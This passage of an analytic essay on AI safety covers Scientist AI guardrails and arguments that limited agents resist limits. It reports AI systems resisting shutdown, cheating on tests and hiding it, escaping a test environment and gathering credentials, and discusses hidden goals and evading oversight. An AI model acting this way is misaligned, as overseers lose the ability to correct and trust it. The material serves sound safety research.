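Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a precise form of this rule. People first name a harm, H. The guardrail compares the probability of H if the system acts with its probability if the system does nothing:

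increase = logit P(H | act) − logit P(H | do nothing),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and a negative increase counts as zero. The guardrail blocks the action if the increase is at least α, a threshold that people set. An increase of 1 means that the odds of harm are about 2.7 times as high.

Suppose H is an outage of a hospital's booking system within a day. The chance of an outage is 1% if nothing changes and 3% if the agent deploys the patch. The increase in log-odds is ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 1.12. A threshold of 1 blocks the patch and a threshold of 2 allows it.

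Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 patches, one a day. The chance of an outage is 1.2% for each of the 900 routine patches, 3% for each of the 80 doubtful ones and 20% for each of the 20 risky ones. Compared with a 1% baseline, the log-odds of an outage rise by about 0.18, 1.12 and 3.21 respectively.

| Threshold α | Patches blocked | Blocked patches that would have been harmless | Extra outages from patches allowed |
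|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 100 | About 94 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | About 983 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 loses about four harmless patches for each outage it prevents. Lowering it from 2 to 1 loses about 49, and from 1 to 0.1 about 490. If an outage does as much damage as losing 100 harmless patches, the best of these thresholds is 1.

This assumes that the probabilities are right. If the predictor gives the risky patches a 2% chance of an outage instead of 20%, their increase is only 0.70. A threshold of 1 then allows all of them, and the extra outages rise from 1.8 to 5.6. A threshold of 0.5 would still block them, which is why Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative margin for error. But if the predictor gives them a 1.2% chance, the same as routine patches, no threshold can separate the two. If it instead overestimates the risk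 of routine patches threefold, at 3.6%, a threshold of 1 blocks all 1,000, which makes the guardrail useless.

Small risks can also accumulate. Ten actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would each be allowed under a threshold of 1. If the increases add up, the chance of harm rises from 1% to about 99%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole period of use, and suggest dividing it among the actions. But a total limit of 1 divided equally among ten actions allows each only 0.1, which would block even the routine patches.

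The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Blocking a patch that closes a security hole leaves the hole open. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

A guardrail needs a predictor that estimates what is likely to happen, but ordinary language models learn from what people write. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained to continue such text would learn to make the same claim.

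Their remedy is contextualisation, which rewrites the training data to show where each claim came from. "The Earth is flat" becomes a true record that a particular website said so on a particular date, and whether the Earth is flat becomes an unknown for the predictor to estimate. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements go into the data as facts.

Suppose the predictor starts with a 50% probability that a hot-water tank at 45 degrees is unsafe. A company that sells energy-saving controls says the tank is safe. If the company would say this with 90% probability whether or not it was true, the statement does not change the predictor's estimate, and neither would a thousand copies of it. Then a public-health laboratory reports that the tank is unsafe. If the laboratory would report this with 90% probability when the tank is unsafe and 5% when it is safe, the odds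 that the tank is unsafe become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

In the 2026 design, a component called the explainer proposes statements that might account for each record. When a record contains a claim, one of those statements must be that the claim is true. The predictor is therefore trained to estimate what is true even in fields where nearly all the data are things people have said. The explainer doesn't have to be neutral. It can propose a misleading argument, as long as the predictor judges each step impartially.

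Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" This change matters for safety because human writing is full of motives such as wanting to survive or to please. *AI Safety* suggests that imitating these motives may explain why some current AI systems break safety rules to protect other AIs, even when doing so doesn't serve the user's goal. A predictor trained on contextualised data would have to explain such behaviour instead of continuing it.

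Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation has to achieve but give no finished algorithm. They also assume that a plain factual statement will keep its intended meaning in fields where the predictor has seen few confirmed facts. They propose testing this assumption by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

### Training without consequences

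Contextualisation is meant to stop the predictor from picking up goals from its data, and the other main safeguard, consequence-invariant training, is meant to stop it from picking them up from its reward. The training procedure scores the predictor only on how well its probabilities match those that a fixed dataset supports. It never rewards or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers.

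This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results, as well as trying two versions in use and keeping whichever is more accurate. Developers can record what happened and add it to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary evidence.

The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, since a guardrail would be useless otherwise. Training can correct the predictor for giving a patch a 3% chance of causing an outage when the evidence supports 20%, but training can't reward it for preventing an outage or punish it for causing one.

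The formal definition uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. If σ is such a relabelling and Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives to y in context x, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, where the predictor's own forecast affects which way it goes. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at −3 must push it left equally hard at +3. Steering the marker to +5 from every starting point would require pushing it right at both places, so the predictor can't do it. But it could steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such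 symmetries the real world has, which they leave open.

They require this symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors. They also accept that the symmetry would be hard to check from a system's behaviour alone.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

A predictor that matched the correct probabilities exactly would be honest, but real training will never produce an exact match. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with its own guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers.

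They start from the claim that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe illness in 100 users who were healthy at first. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages per user. If each message has an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the chance that all 10,000 are misjudged is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

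They then group all possible predictors by loss, which measures how far a predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply the share in any group. At any point in training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C could be a billion with the same R, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors.

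The theorem follows from simple arithmetic once C and R are given, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

The figure 10^−20,000 is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. In practice, 10,000 errors can have a single cause. A predictor that had never learned that gradual isolation from friends harms people might misjudge every one of those messages. If one predictor in a hundred at some level of loss had this gap, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that errors across many answers tend to change the loss, and they require training to include a minimum share of safety questions. This should help with familiar dangers, but less with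 harms that the training questions rarely cover.

### What the safety case assumes

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The data and starting probabilities are neutral | Someone could choose them so that honest answers do harm |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | The predictor might answer a different question from the one asked |
| Training has no signal from consequences | The predictor could learn to steer events |
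| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | The bound could be too weak to be useful |
| Training doesn't favour them by accident | They could become common during training |
| The guardrail would be good enough if the probabilities were correct | Small permitted risks could add up to a large one |
| The surrounding software follows explicit, audited rules | Hidden goals could enter through the software |

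If these assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals that cause the named harm. A weaker result applies even if C is not small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the correct probabilities, and the system would then be as safe as a guardrail that used them. But this result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't rule out danger at finite levels of computing power.

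The safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, dangers that don't show up in the data, or interactions between several predictors. It also leaves people to define H. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect one is enough here, because only the guardrail uses it. However, if H covers only outages, the guardrail won't block a patch that leaks patient records.

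According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor, but the guardrail still has to block some useful work, as in the hospital patches example.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose customers will panic if a predictor announces that a run on their bank is likely. The chance of a run is 5% after a low forecast and 99% after a high one, so forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct.

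A predictor rewarded for accuracy after the event would score better by announcing 99% than by announcing 5%, because a near-certain outcome is easier to forecast. Its expected squared error would be 0.0099 rather than 0.0475. Rewarding accuracy could therefore teach it to cause bank runs.

Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive because published forecasts never earn a score. The predictor instead answers a conditional question: if the system published the forecast q, how likely would the event be? The surrounding software looks for a forecast that remains correct after publication,

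q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do" means that the software sets the forecast itself. If several values of q satisfy this, it chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. Here it would publish 5%. If none does, it can choose the value that comes closest.

This deals with the predictor's incentive, but someone still has to write a rule that may determine whether the bank survives. The predictor must also accurately predict the effects of unpublished forecasts, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

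### Knowledge the predictor does not report

A neural network might contain information that is missing from its answers. For example, its internal state could represent that a patch will leak patient records while its output gives a low probability of harm. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge".

The explainer is a partial answer. For the patch, it might propose the statements "this patch changes the login code" and "the change lets outsiders read records". The predictor gives each a probability, and the final answer depends on them. If the stated reasons don't support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises. People can also ask the predictor about each statement separately.

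However, the explainer may be unable to put some knowledge into words, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they haven't fully solved this problem. They argue that they don't need to, because hidden knowledge would be dangerous only if it led to a coordinated pattern of false answers, which they expect to be rare. This reply offers no extra protection if their argument that such patterns are rare is wrong.

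### Goals that arise inside the predictor

A harmless training objective could still produce a network with goals of its own. Planning is a very general way to solve difficult problems, so a network that has to predict many kinds of events might develop an internal planner.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither do the correct probabilities that training aims for, so any danger must arise during training. A network with a hidden goal would have to answer most questions well while falsifying the safety judgements that mattered to its plan, and nothing in training would reward it for doing so. The correct probabilities may include a theory that a malicious agent exists, but a predictor can describe such an agent without being one. If the predictor gave this theory more weight, it would report a higher risk, and the guardrail would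 block more actions.

Much depends on whether training could favour hidden goals by accident. Training favours whatever internal machinery helps with prediction, rather than picking at random from all predictors with the same loss. Planning machinery might help a network predict people and other AI systems, so C could be large even if training never rewarded harm. But a network that can simulate someone else's plans doesn't necessarily have plans of its own.

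Bengio and colleagues propose testing this by comparing predictors with similar losses and checking whether information that affects training, such as the gradients used to adjust the network, could identify the dangerous ones. If it could, training might accidentally favour them.

### Larger systems built on the predictor

LawZero states that the case does not by itself cover larger, more capable agentic systems built on the predictor. This is a serious limit because much of the useful work people want from AI requires action. In the hospital example, another agent writes and deploys the patches. That agent has goals, so proving that the predictor has none doesn't show that the combined system is safe.

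The predictor can become part of an agent without any change to its training. A user could ask it what an expert with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Together, the user and the predictor could pursue the user's goal even if every answer were honest. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest limiting public users to factual questions that don't concern the behaviour of agents, and using a second copy of the system to screen out harmful requests. This would make misuse harder but would also exclude useful questions, such as how patients will respond to a new booking system.

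When a system has to act, Bengio and colleagues would put its goals in software that people can read and audit. This should work for simple tasks such as searching a database. It is harder when the software calls on another capable agent, whose goals may be hidden in its own neural network. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one part of a wider system with independent verification and operational controls. For a patch, these controls could include a trial on a copy of the booking system and a quick way to undo the change.

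### What exists so far

Scientist AI was still mainly a proposal in late 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way, with tests planned for each component. The safety case followed in July and suggested experiments, but it reported no results from a working system.

In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, a study of existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by masking part of it or by adding random noise, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use this kind of masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could recognise from such masking that it is being trained. The study is relevant to safety testing in general,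 but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

One proposed experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective, then compare it with ordinary models for safety and accuracy. LawZero is also working on extending the approach to agents. It expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other AI systems, but its research page lists no measurements of how much harm they would prevent or how much useful work they would block.

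## The view that limits will fail or make the agent useless

Some sceptics expect a limited agent to remove its limits. Others expect the limits to stay in place but fail to prevent the danger, or to make the agent so much worse than an unlimited one that nobody will use it. A designer may be able to answer one of these objections but not another.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the best-known argument that a limited agent will not stay limited. Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a satisficer whose goal is met once its expected score reaches a threshold. For example, with a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

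1. The satisficer accepts any action that brings its expected score up to the threshold.
2. A maximiser with the same goal expects to score at least as much as a satisficer, because it never passes over a better decision.
3. An agent that can improve itself can easily turn itself into a maximiser, whereas carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer may be hard.
4. Becoming a maximiser is therefore an acceptable way to reach the threshold, and often the easiest.

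Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless programmers manage to forbid every version of this move. He allows an exception to the second premise when others penalise an agent for being a maximiser. This could matter in practice, since people who found a maximiser on their servers would probably shut it down.

The premises show only that the satisficer may convert itself into a maximiser. In the comments, a reader called BruceyB gave a case where it must. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2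 = 9, so she can meet her target only by rewriting herself.

The example depends on the size of the losing prize. If that prize were nine paperclips, Sally would already expect nine and would have no need to change. The example also requires her to make each decision separately. A satisficer that chose a strategy for the whole show in advance could plan to refuse the first prize without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this point but took it to mean that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway.

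Other readers objected that whether a satisficer has a reason to become a maximiser depends on how it is defined, and Armstrong agreed. If ten paperclips are worth no more to the agent than nine, it is already maximising a capped score and gains nothing by changing. If its score falls when it makes too many, it has a reason to stay as it is, because a paperclip maximiser would overshoot. The SatisfIA group's agents, which aim for a target range, are closer to this second kind.

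The argument also assumes that the agent can modify itself and knows how. A language model in ordinary use can't edit its own weights. But many current agents can write programs and start other agents, and building a separate maximiser would serve a satisficer just as well as becoming one. A designer could withhold those abilities from an agent that books travel without making it much less useful, but an agent that writes software would be far less useful without them.

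### Successors that do not quantilize

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who study agents that are part of the world they act on, raise a related problem for quantilizers. A quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself, or to build new agents that quantilize, because its rule applies only to how it chooses an action and not to how any resulting agent chooses.

This is a weaker claim than Armstrong's, since an agent with no reason to keep a limit may also have no reason to remove it. The base policy also gives some protection. Suppose human engineers set up an unlimited optimiser in one task out of 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make this at most 100 times as likely, so it would happen in at most 1% of tasks. That may be tolerable for one task, but over 100 independent tasks the chance that it happens at least once could reach 63%, and nothing guarantees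 that the change would be reversible. The base rate could also be much higher. Machine-learning engineers routinely train optimisers, so a base policy that imitates them offers little protection against this.

Limited agents do have one advantage. Demski and Garrabrant note that the formal results on how an agent could trust its future self apply only to limited decision rules, such as satisficers, which aim for a threshold. These results partly explain how a satisficer could approve a successor, but there is no comparable explanation for more ambitious agents.

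### Tools that recommend agency

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong extends the argument to systems that only give advice, though he calls this version somewhat weaker. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best plan that uses the user's own resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so for many goals the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

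One objection is that a tool does only what its user asks. A reader pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't return a route to Timbuktu. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't restrict what the plan contains. That is true of a tool that searches over all possible plans, but a route planner searches only over roads, so none of its plans could make it an agent. The argument applies only to a tool whose possible plans include changes to itself, and which models itself well enough to predict what those changes would achieve.

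Such a tool might also use its answer to influence the user. A discussion titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes a medical system that eliminates a patient's disease at no cost by sending him a report so frightening that he kills himself. The discussion's reply is that a tool can search for an answer separately from choosing how to present it, so that it never selects a report for its effect on the reader. LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers has a similar purpose. Neither measure stops a person from following the tool's honest plan for building an agent.

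### Power-seeking without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that counts against the idea that an agent will seek power less if it optimises less hard. The paper calls a decision rule "retargetable" if changing its goal can change which kind of outcome it brings about. If one set of outcomes is several times as large as another, then under many such rules most goals favour the larger set. Staying switched on usually leaves more outcomes open than being switched off, so most goals favour staying on.

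Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. The maximiser takes the best outcome, while the satisficer picks at random among those that score at least 3.

| Score for dying | Arrangements | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
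|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 6 | 67% | 67% |

A quantilizer that picks evenly from the best two outcomes gives the same figures as the satisficer. The average chance of survival is the same in each case because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and every outcome takes each position in the ranking equally often. Limiting optimisation changes how strongly an agent favours survival under a particular goal, but not its average chance of survival across all the rankings.

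An agent that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random also survives 67% of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable. So "tends to seek power" can describe an agent that does nothing to secure power. The maximiser is more worrying than the random agent because it always survives when its goal favours survival, and the satisficer falls between the two.

For quantilizers, the proof assumes a base policy that gives every outcome the same probability, but a quantilizer is supposed to be safe because its base policy rarely chooses dangerous outcomes. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 possible plans include disabling the agent's off-switch. Averaged over all rearrangements of the scores, a quantilizer with a uniform base policy picks one of these plans 90% of the time, whatever q is. If the base policy is instead a human with only a 0.1% chance of choosing one of the 900, a quantilizer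 with q = 0.1 picks one at most 1% of the time, whatever the scores are. The theorem is a good reason to distrust quantilizers with uninformative base policies, but it doesn't weaken the case for quantilizers with well-chosen ones.

In the theorem, "most" means most of the ways of shuffling scores among outcomes, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling. Similarly, knowing that most arrangements of letters are not words is little help in predicting what a writer will type. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world, and they describe the step from their theorem to the internal goals of trained agents as speculation.

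They also give a reason to think that usefulness itself brings the problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to escape a room full of traps to find most of the treasure. DQN, an older learning method, was too poor at exploring to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it go further. A better method can learn to leave, and most rewards that depend on what the agent sees at the end then favour leaving, because there is far more to see outside. People value a training method for its ability to produce agents for many tasks, which is close to what "retargetable" means. The theorem does not apply to an agent that always takes the same action, but such an agent is useless for almost everything.

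Many systems are possible between those extremes. A translation service can be retargeted from French to Polish, but if it chooses only among pieces of text, keeping itself switched on is not one of its options. Drexler's services depend on this distinction.

### Paying to control the off-switch

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a set of theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown. Ideally, such an agent would shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, would not try to prevent or cause the press, and would otherwise do its work well. Thornley asks which ordinary-looking assumptions make this hard.

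*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) models an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Its preferences also follow a weak version of the independence axiom, a standard rule about preferences between gambles. The agent plans by working backwards from its last decision, and it cares only about what happens after any tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

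Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it can achieve with the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Most agents can achieve more while running, so many would try to prevent it. Thornley also shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence whether the button is pressed.

A simple agent illustrates the effect of patience. It earns 1 point at every step while it is on, and values each step at δ times the one before. If someone presses the button after the current step, the agent loses future rewards worth δ/(1 − δ). It will therefore pay any cost c to prevent the pressing as long as

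c < g × δ/(1 − δ).

If there is a 10% chance of a press, an agent with δ = 0.9 will give up as much as 0.9 points to prevent it. At δ = 0.99 it will give up 9.9 points, and at δ = 0.999 almost 100. Long projects require patience, which means a high δ, so the agents that could do the most work would also have the strongest reason to interfere. MONA avoids much of this problem by using short horizons, which make the agent impatient.

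Another option is to give the agent an aversion to tampering, dropping the assumption that it cares only about what follows. A fixed penalty of 50 points, however, would restrain the agent with δ = 0.99 but not the one with δ = 0.999. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls for a stronger priority. Under "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so no amount of completed work could make up for disobeying a shutdown instruction. But avoiding even a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying would then matter more than the entire task, and the agent might spend all its effort on reducing that chance.

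Thornley's own proposal uses incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer making five cups of tea in ten minutes to making three, but have no preference between anything it could do in ten minutes and anything it could do in twenty. An indifferent agent would choose the longer run if someone added a small bonus to it, whereas this agent would still have no preference. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley and co-workers trained simple agents towards this behaviour in small grid worlds, but this is far from showing that the behaviour would persist in an agent running a company. Still, the work suggests that the theorems are best read as a list of assumptions that a designer might drop.

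### Proofs that safety and generality conflict

Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan claim a broader result. Their paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), which originally had "Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, proves that no system can be safe, trusted and general at once, under strict definitions of those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is general if it can solve every problem a person can solve.

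The proof is related to Alan Turing's argument that no program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop. Suppose a program G queries the system about whether G will ever stop. If the system answers yes, G runs forever. If the system answers no or declines to answer, G stops. Either definite answer would be false, so a safe system has to decline, and G then stops. A person who trusts the system can correctly conclude in a few lines that G stops, but the system can't give that answer.

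The mathematics is sound, but these definitions are far from the ordinary meanings of the words. A system that never says anything false would count as safe even if it helped someone make a weapon, while one false claim among a billion harmless ones would make a system unsafe. A system that cured diseases and ran factories would not count as general if it declined to answer one contrived question about itself. The result does show that a perfectly reliable system must sometimes decline to answer, which few designers would object to. The newer title, which replaces "Safe" with "Accurate", describes the result better.

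*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a general system as one that can run any computation and modify itself. The paper argues that an algorithm can check whether such a system is safe at one fixed instant, but can't certify that it will stay safe as it modifies itself. Only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in the relevant way, could be certified permanently. A second general system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would need a supervisor too.

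If this is correct, it is a serious obstacle to certifying an agent once and letting it rewrite itself indefinitely. But a designer could freeze the agent and check each new version before use, as Drexler recommends. Results of this type usually rule out a method that gives the right verdict on every possible system. They still allow a checker that accepts only changes with a valid proof of safety and rejects everything else, including many harmless changes. That checker would make the agent less useful, perhaps severely so, but the theorem does not determine by how much.

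### A limit that nobody can place

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, begin with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that really does best on its training objective. They split the gap between the trained model and the best possible one into three errors:

gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

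Approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function, estimation error because training uses limited data, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective is also an imperfect proxy for the real goal, and strong optimisation can make results worse if the tail of the proxy's errors is thick enough. Nobody can write down the real goal exactly, so we can't measure that tail or find in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm.

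Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's size. But if nobody knows where the breaking point is, a developer can't tell whether a given limit is tight enough, and a limit tight enough for any possible breaking point might make the agent useless.

Some steps in this argument are stronger than others. The three errors are standard and uncontroversial, but showing that they are not zero proves very little, since even a sound bridge differs slightly from its drawings. The results about tails hold for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues' claim that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose systems rests on judgement, and so does their expectation that such systems will resist control. They acknowledge that some philosophers dispute that expectation. Even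 if developers can't calculate the breaking point beforehand, they can look for it by experiment in particular systems.

### The competitive case for agents

Even if an agent's limits are possible and stable, the agent can still lose in the market. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, both economically and in intelligence.

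The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast. Removing the person also speeds up the system more as the software improves. If the software and the person each take one second, removing the person makes the system twice as fast. If the software later takes a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the system about 100 times as fast.

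People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

This is a strong argument against requiring human approval for every action in fast work. It is much weaker against automatic limits, because a guardrail or a spending cap can work at the speed of software. It is also weaker when decisions are slow anyway, such as choosing a site for a hospital. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

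The less obvious argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a bacterium dies, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. It would need roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it could test the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Branwen finds the same advantage throughout machine learning, in systems that choose their training examples, the length of their calculations or the design of their own networks. AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

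Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose not to act. The conclusion holds if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring.

The weak point in this reasoning is that it compares agents by score. An agent with more options is sure to do at least as well only if the score measures what people want. The same reasoning would show that an unlimited agent is never worse than a limited one, but on the list of energy plans, the maximiser outscores the quantilizer by choosing the plan that spreads Legionella.

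Many of Branwen's examples also involve very mild choices. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine more closely is choosing an action in his sense, but this does not give it goals about anything outside the photograph. Designers could keep much of this internal choice in a system that cannot act on the world. Choosing experiments is harder to separate from acting, and Scientist AI would leave that to people.

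### Where the intelligence sits

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagrees with Branwen about where a system's intelligence comes from. He argues that training a large model to predict static data is very hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter. The forklift is the predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation, and the adapter turns it into a chatbot. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits.

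If Barak is right, developers could put most of their money and effort into a predictor with no goals, then build small, specialised agents on top of it. That would make the division between Scientist AI and the systems it guards much less expensive than Branwen's argument suggests.

His figure describes a model from 2022, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. The share of computation is also a poor measure of danger, because an adapter that uses little computation could still determine what a very capable predictor is used for. Programmers connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access in June 2020. Barak's reply is good evidence that a system can be highly intelligent without having goals, but much weaker evidence that people will keep it that way.

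### Does training for effectiveness produce drive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers may not have this choice. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reason that training rewards whatever succeeds, and that longer and harder tasks require more initiative. Systems trained to complete such tasks will therefore tend to become more driven and behave more like agents, whether or not anyone wants them to.

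Their evidence includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and, according to some users, hid the cheating in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this, but the training had rewarded cheating that escaped notice. They also cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. These cases illustrate well that a system can overcome obstacles in ways its developers didn't intend, which is a problem for any limit that works as an obstacle.

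They are weaker evidence for goals that extend beyond the task. A model that cheats to pass a test may have no goals beyond it, and Drexler would expect training on bounded tasks to remove such goals because pursuing them wastes effort. Unwanted drive also varies with how developers train their models. Cheating rates on CheatBench differed widely between capable models, so a model's effectiveness doesn't determine how often it cheats. But even the lowest rate was far from zero, and the OpenAI agents that gathered credentials went well beyond their own tasks.

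### Impossible, unstable, costly or unpopular

The speed limiter on a lorry shows how these objections differ. Engineers can build one, but a driver may tamper with it, it slows deliveries, and haulage firms might not fit it unless the law required them to. A tamper-proof seal would solve only the first of these problems.

Only the theorems suggest that a limit on AI might be impossible, and each rules out a particular combination of properties. A designer can give up one of those properties, for instance by letting the system decline some questions or by freezing it between checks. None of the theorems rules out a quantilizer with a sound base policy or a purchasing agent whose bank enforces a £200 limit.

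Instability is a danger mainly when the limit exists only in the agent's own decision rule and the agent can change that rule or build something that lacks the limit. The bank's limit stays in force even if the agent rewrites itself, although a capable enough agent might find another way to pay. How much a limit reduces the agent's usefulness varies by task. Adoption depends on what competitors, customers and governments do, so a new law could change it even if the technology stayed the same.

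Sceptics can be right about the danger even if limits are possible. If one developer has enough to gain from removing a limit that all the others keep, the others' restraint will not protect anyone from that developer's agent.

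## How much usefulness safety limits cost in working systems

A safety limit reduces an agent's usefulness by the difference between what the agent achieves without the limit and what it achieves with it. Researchers can measure both in a simulator such as Safety Gym, where the limits, when they worked, reduced the reward by at least two-thirds. Operators of working systems rarely measure performance without the limit, because an operator who needs a limit won't switch it off to measure the difference. They usually compare the limited agent with whatever did the job before, which at least shows whether the agent is worth having.

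### Cooling two buildings

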